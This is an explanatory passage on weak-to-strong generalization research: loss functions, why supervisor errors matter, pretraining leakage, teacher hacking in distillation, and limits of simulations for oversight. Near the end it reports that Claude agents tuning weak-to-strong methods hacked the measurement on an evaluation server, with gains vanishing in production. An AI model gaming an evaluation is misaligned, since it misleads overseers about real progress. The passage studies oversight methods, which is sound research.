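Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but the results were worst for training reward models on preference data, the task closest to RLHF and RLAIF. Burns and colleagues measured only the accuracy of these reward models and did not train a policy against them, so the experiment does not show how they would perform under optimisation.

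The confidence loss lets the student keep its own opinion when it disagrees with a label. It mixes the weak label *w* with the student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1 and written $\hat{h}$, so that the student trains towards

$$(1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,\hat{h}$$

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student leans towards "yes". With α at 0.5, the target probability of "yes" is 0.65, and the student keeps its answer. With α at 0.2, the target is 0.44, and training pushes the student towards "no".

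This may partly explain a weaker result in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025), which set α to 0.2 and tested GPT-2 models on preferences about harmlessness. The confidence loss improved performance only slightly. Reverse cross-entropy, which weights the disagreement by the student's own probabilities, beat the standard loss more consistently. The models and the task also differed from those behind OpenAI's best result, so the smaller effect does not refute that result.

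### Whether the supervisor's errors resemble human ones

How far a student can surpass its supervisor depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of questions. If its mistakes are random, a student that fits the labels well will give the right answer a probability of about 0.7 on every question. By picking the most probable answer, it will be right every time, for a PGR of 1 if the ceiling is 100%. If the supervisor always fails on the same recognisable 30% of questions, a student that fits the labels perfectly will fail on them too, for a PGR of 0.

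Real errors lie between these extremes. In early tests with artificial supervisors, Burns and colleagues found that students outperformed a supervisor by a wider margin when its errors were harder to imitate. They also found that larger students copied fewer of a small model's errors than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to learn them.

A language model may copy human errors much more easily than a small model's errors, because it has learned from vast amounts of human writing to predict what people would say. A future model might therefore reproduce its human supervisors' mistakes even though GPT-4 did not reproduce a small model's. Burns and colleagues call this difference imitation saliency, and name it as one of two main disanalogies between their experiment and the problem it represents. They suggest testing it by having third-graders supervise today's strongest models.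 Later studies have mostly kept a model as the supervisor.

Changing the pair of models can also change the result. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) repeated the experiment with newer open-weight models and compared each student's gain with its similarity to the supervisor. Two models that make the same mistakes cannot correct each other on those questions, even if one is stronger. A human supervisor's mistakes may overlap with the student's to a different extent than a model supervisor's do, so a human may not produce the same gain.

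Some improvements depend on the supervisor being a model. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a network to predict which weak labels are correct, then trains the student only on those labels. The paper describes the result as near-lossless, and repeating the process with successively larger students increased the gains. But the network bases its predictions on the weak model's hidden states, the numbers that model computes internally. Human annotators have no equivalent, though a developer might try to predict their errors from response times or stated confidence.

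### Whether the student already knows the answer

Burns and colleagues expected training on weak labels to work because a strong pretrained model should already know much of what it needs, so the labels only have to bring this knowledge out. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, go further and identify pretraining as a prerequisite. They prove that the method can work when pretraining has already brought the student close enough to a good solution. In their analysis, performance improves and then levels off at a point set by the supervisor's bias.

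The second disanalogy that Burns and colleagues name is pretraining leakage. GPT-4's pretraining data probably contained questions much like those in the tests, with answers written by people. A model that surpasses people would have to learn some skills by other means, such as reinforcement learning. Weak labels might be worse at bringing out those skills, so the results could be too optimistic.

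"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" offers one piece of evidence that weak supervision can draw on knowledge that did not come from human answers. In one experiment, AlexNet, an early image classifier, supervised models that had learned from unlabelled images, and these students outperformed it. However, recognising objects in images is very different from judging whether a long program is safe.

The student's advantage also depends on when training stops. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data, as the student began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. On language questions, stopping at the best moment raised the PGR by 0.15, but finding that moment required correct labels, which a real supervisor would not have. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training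 the student for too long, and says that the supervisor's labels need to be well calibrated.

According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), earlier theories attribute the student's success to its greater capacity, stronger or different regularisation (limits on how closely it fits the labels), or early stopping. A student trained until it fitted every label might lose its advantage.

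### Teacher hacking

Simulations can also test whether a distilled student that moves closer to its teacher also moves closer to the truth. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) adds a third model, the oracle, whose probabilities are treated as the truth. The paper defines teacher hacking as training that moves the student closer to the teacher but further from the oracle.

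Suppose the oracle gives a token a probability of 0.7 at some prefix, while the teacher gives it 0.8. A student that starts at 0.5 approaches both at first. Once it passes 0.7, it keeps approaching the teacher but moves away from the oracle.

The oracle was Flan-T5-XL, a Google model with 3 billion parameters. In the main experiment, the teacher had 800 million parameters and the student 250 million. Both first learned from the oracle's summaries of 25,000 news articles. The teacher then summarised 200,000 articles. The student trained on these summaries for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, minimising the forward KL between the teacher's probabilities and its own.

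The student's divergence from the teacher kept falling, but its divergence from the oracle fell and then rose. The researchers measured both on articles that the student had not trained on, which distinguishes teacher hacking from ordinary overfitting, because an overfitted student would have stopped getting closer to the teacher on those articles. The harm was modest, since the divergence from the oracle stayed between about 18.8 and 19.8 for most of the run.

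Hacking did not occur when the teacher wrote new summaries for every epoch, or when the student wrote them and the teacher supplied its probabilities. It also did not occur in the first one to three epochs on fixed data. The teacher was the same in all these runs, so its errors alone cannot explain the difference.

Tiapkin and colleagues attribute it to the variety of the training text. To test this, they kept the number of summaries constant but used half as many articles with two summaries each, or a fifth as many with five each. The student ended about as close to the teacher as before, but further from the oracle. When they instead enlarged the dataset by generating two or three summaries for every article, the problem lessened.

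A plausible explanation is that 50 passes over the same text let the student learn the teacher's quirks on those particular summaries. With fresh text, the student has to learn patterns that hold across many summaries, and the teacher shares more of these with the oracle.

Without an oracle, a developer can still look for a warning sign of hacking in the divergence from the teacher. On a log-log plot, this divergence fell along a straight line with fresh text, but with fixed text it departed from that line at about the time hacking began.

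Imitating a teacher can harm a student even when it trains on fresh text. A student that starts closer to the truth than its teacher will get worse whatever text it trains on, as Feng and colleagues saw when they distilled a small model into a stronger one. The Qwen students that collapsed into repetitive text also trained on fresh rollouts, but their long chains of reasoning left more room for such drift than the short summaries in the T5 experiment.

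### Carrying results over to people and products

A simulation is most convincing when it isolates a cause. Tiapkin and colleagues changed only the source of the text, and hacking disappeared. They also measured the student's distance from the truth more precisely than would have been possible with human raters. Such a result shows that a mechanism exists, but not how often it matters in products.

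Researchers can also use simulations to compare methods, but a comparison becomes less reliable when they try many methods on the same simulation. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods for weak-to-strong supervision. They reached a PGR of 0.23 with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervising a 4-billion-parameter one. Claude agents then worked on the problem for five days, a total of 800 hours across all agents, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000.

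The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the nine agents could check their ideas on an evaluation server and that the gains vanished in production. Anthropic says the agents hacked the measurement in ways it had not anticipated, and it now considers designing good evaluations the main bottleneck. Some of the 0.97 score may therefore reflect a method fitted to two small models and one set of tests.

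It is even harder to estimate a system's level of safety from a simulation. Even with a high PGR of 0.8, if the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, the student is right only 84% of the time and gets about one case in six wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on which cases it gets wrong and how much harm those errors do, and the simulation has no users who could be harmed. To estimate error rates in deployment, developers need to observe the deployed system or test it under very similar conditions.

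Evidence about human error has to come from people, because annotators get tired, misread instructions and can be persuaded by confident writing, while randomly flipped labels imitate only their inconsistency. Human checks can be affordable if simulation has already narrowed the choice. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers $242 to assess one model's answers to 805 instructions, so a developer could compare dozens of methods in simulation and have people judge the best few.
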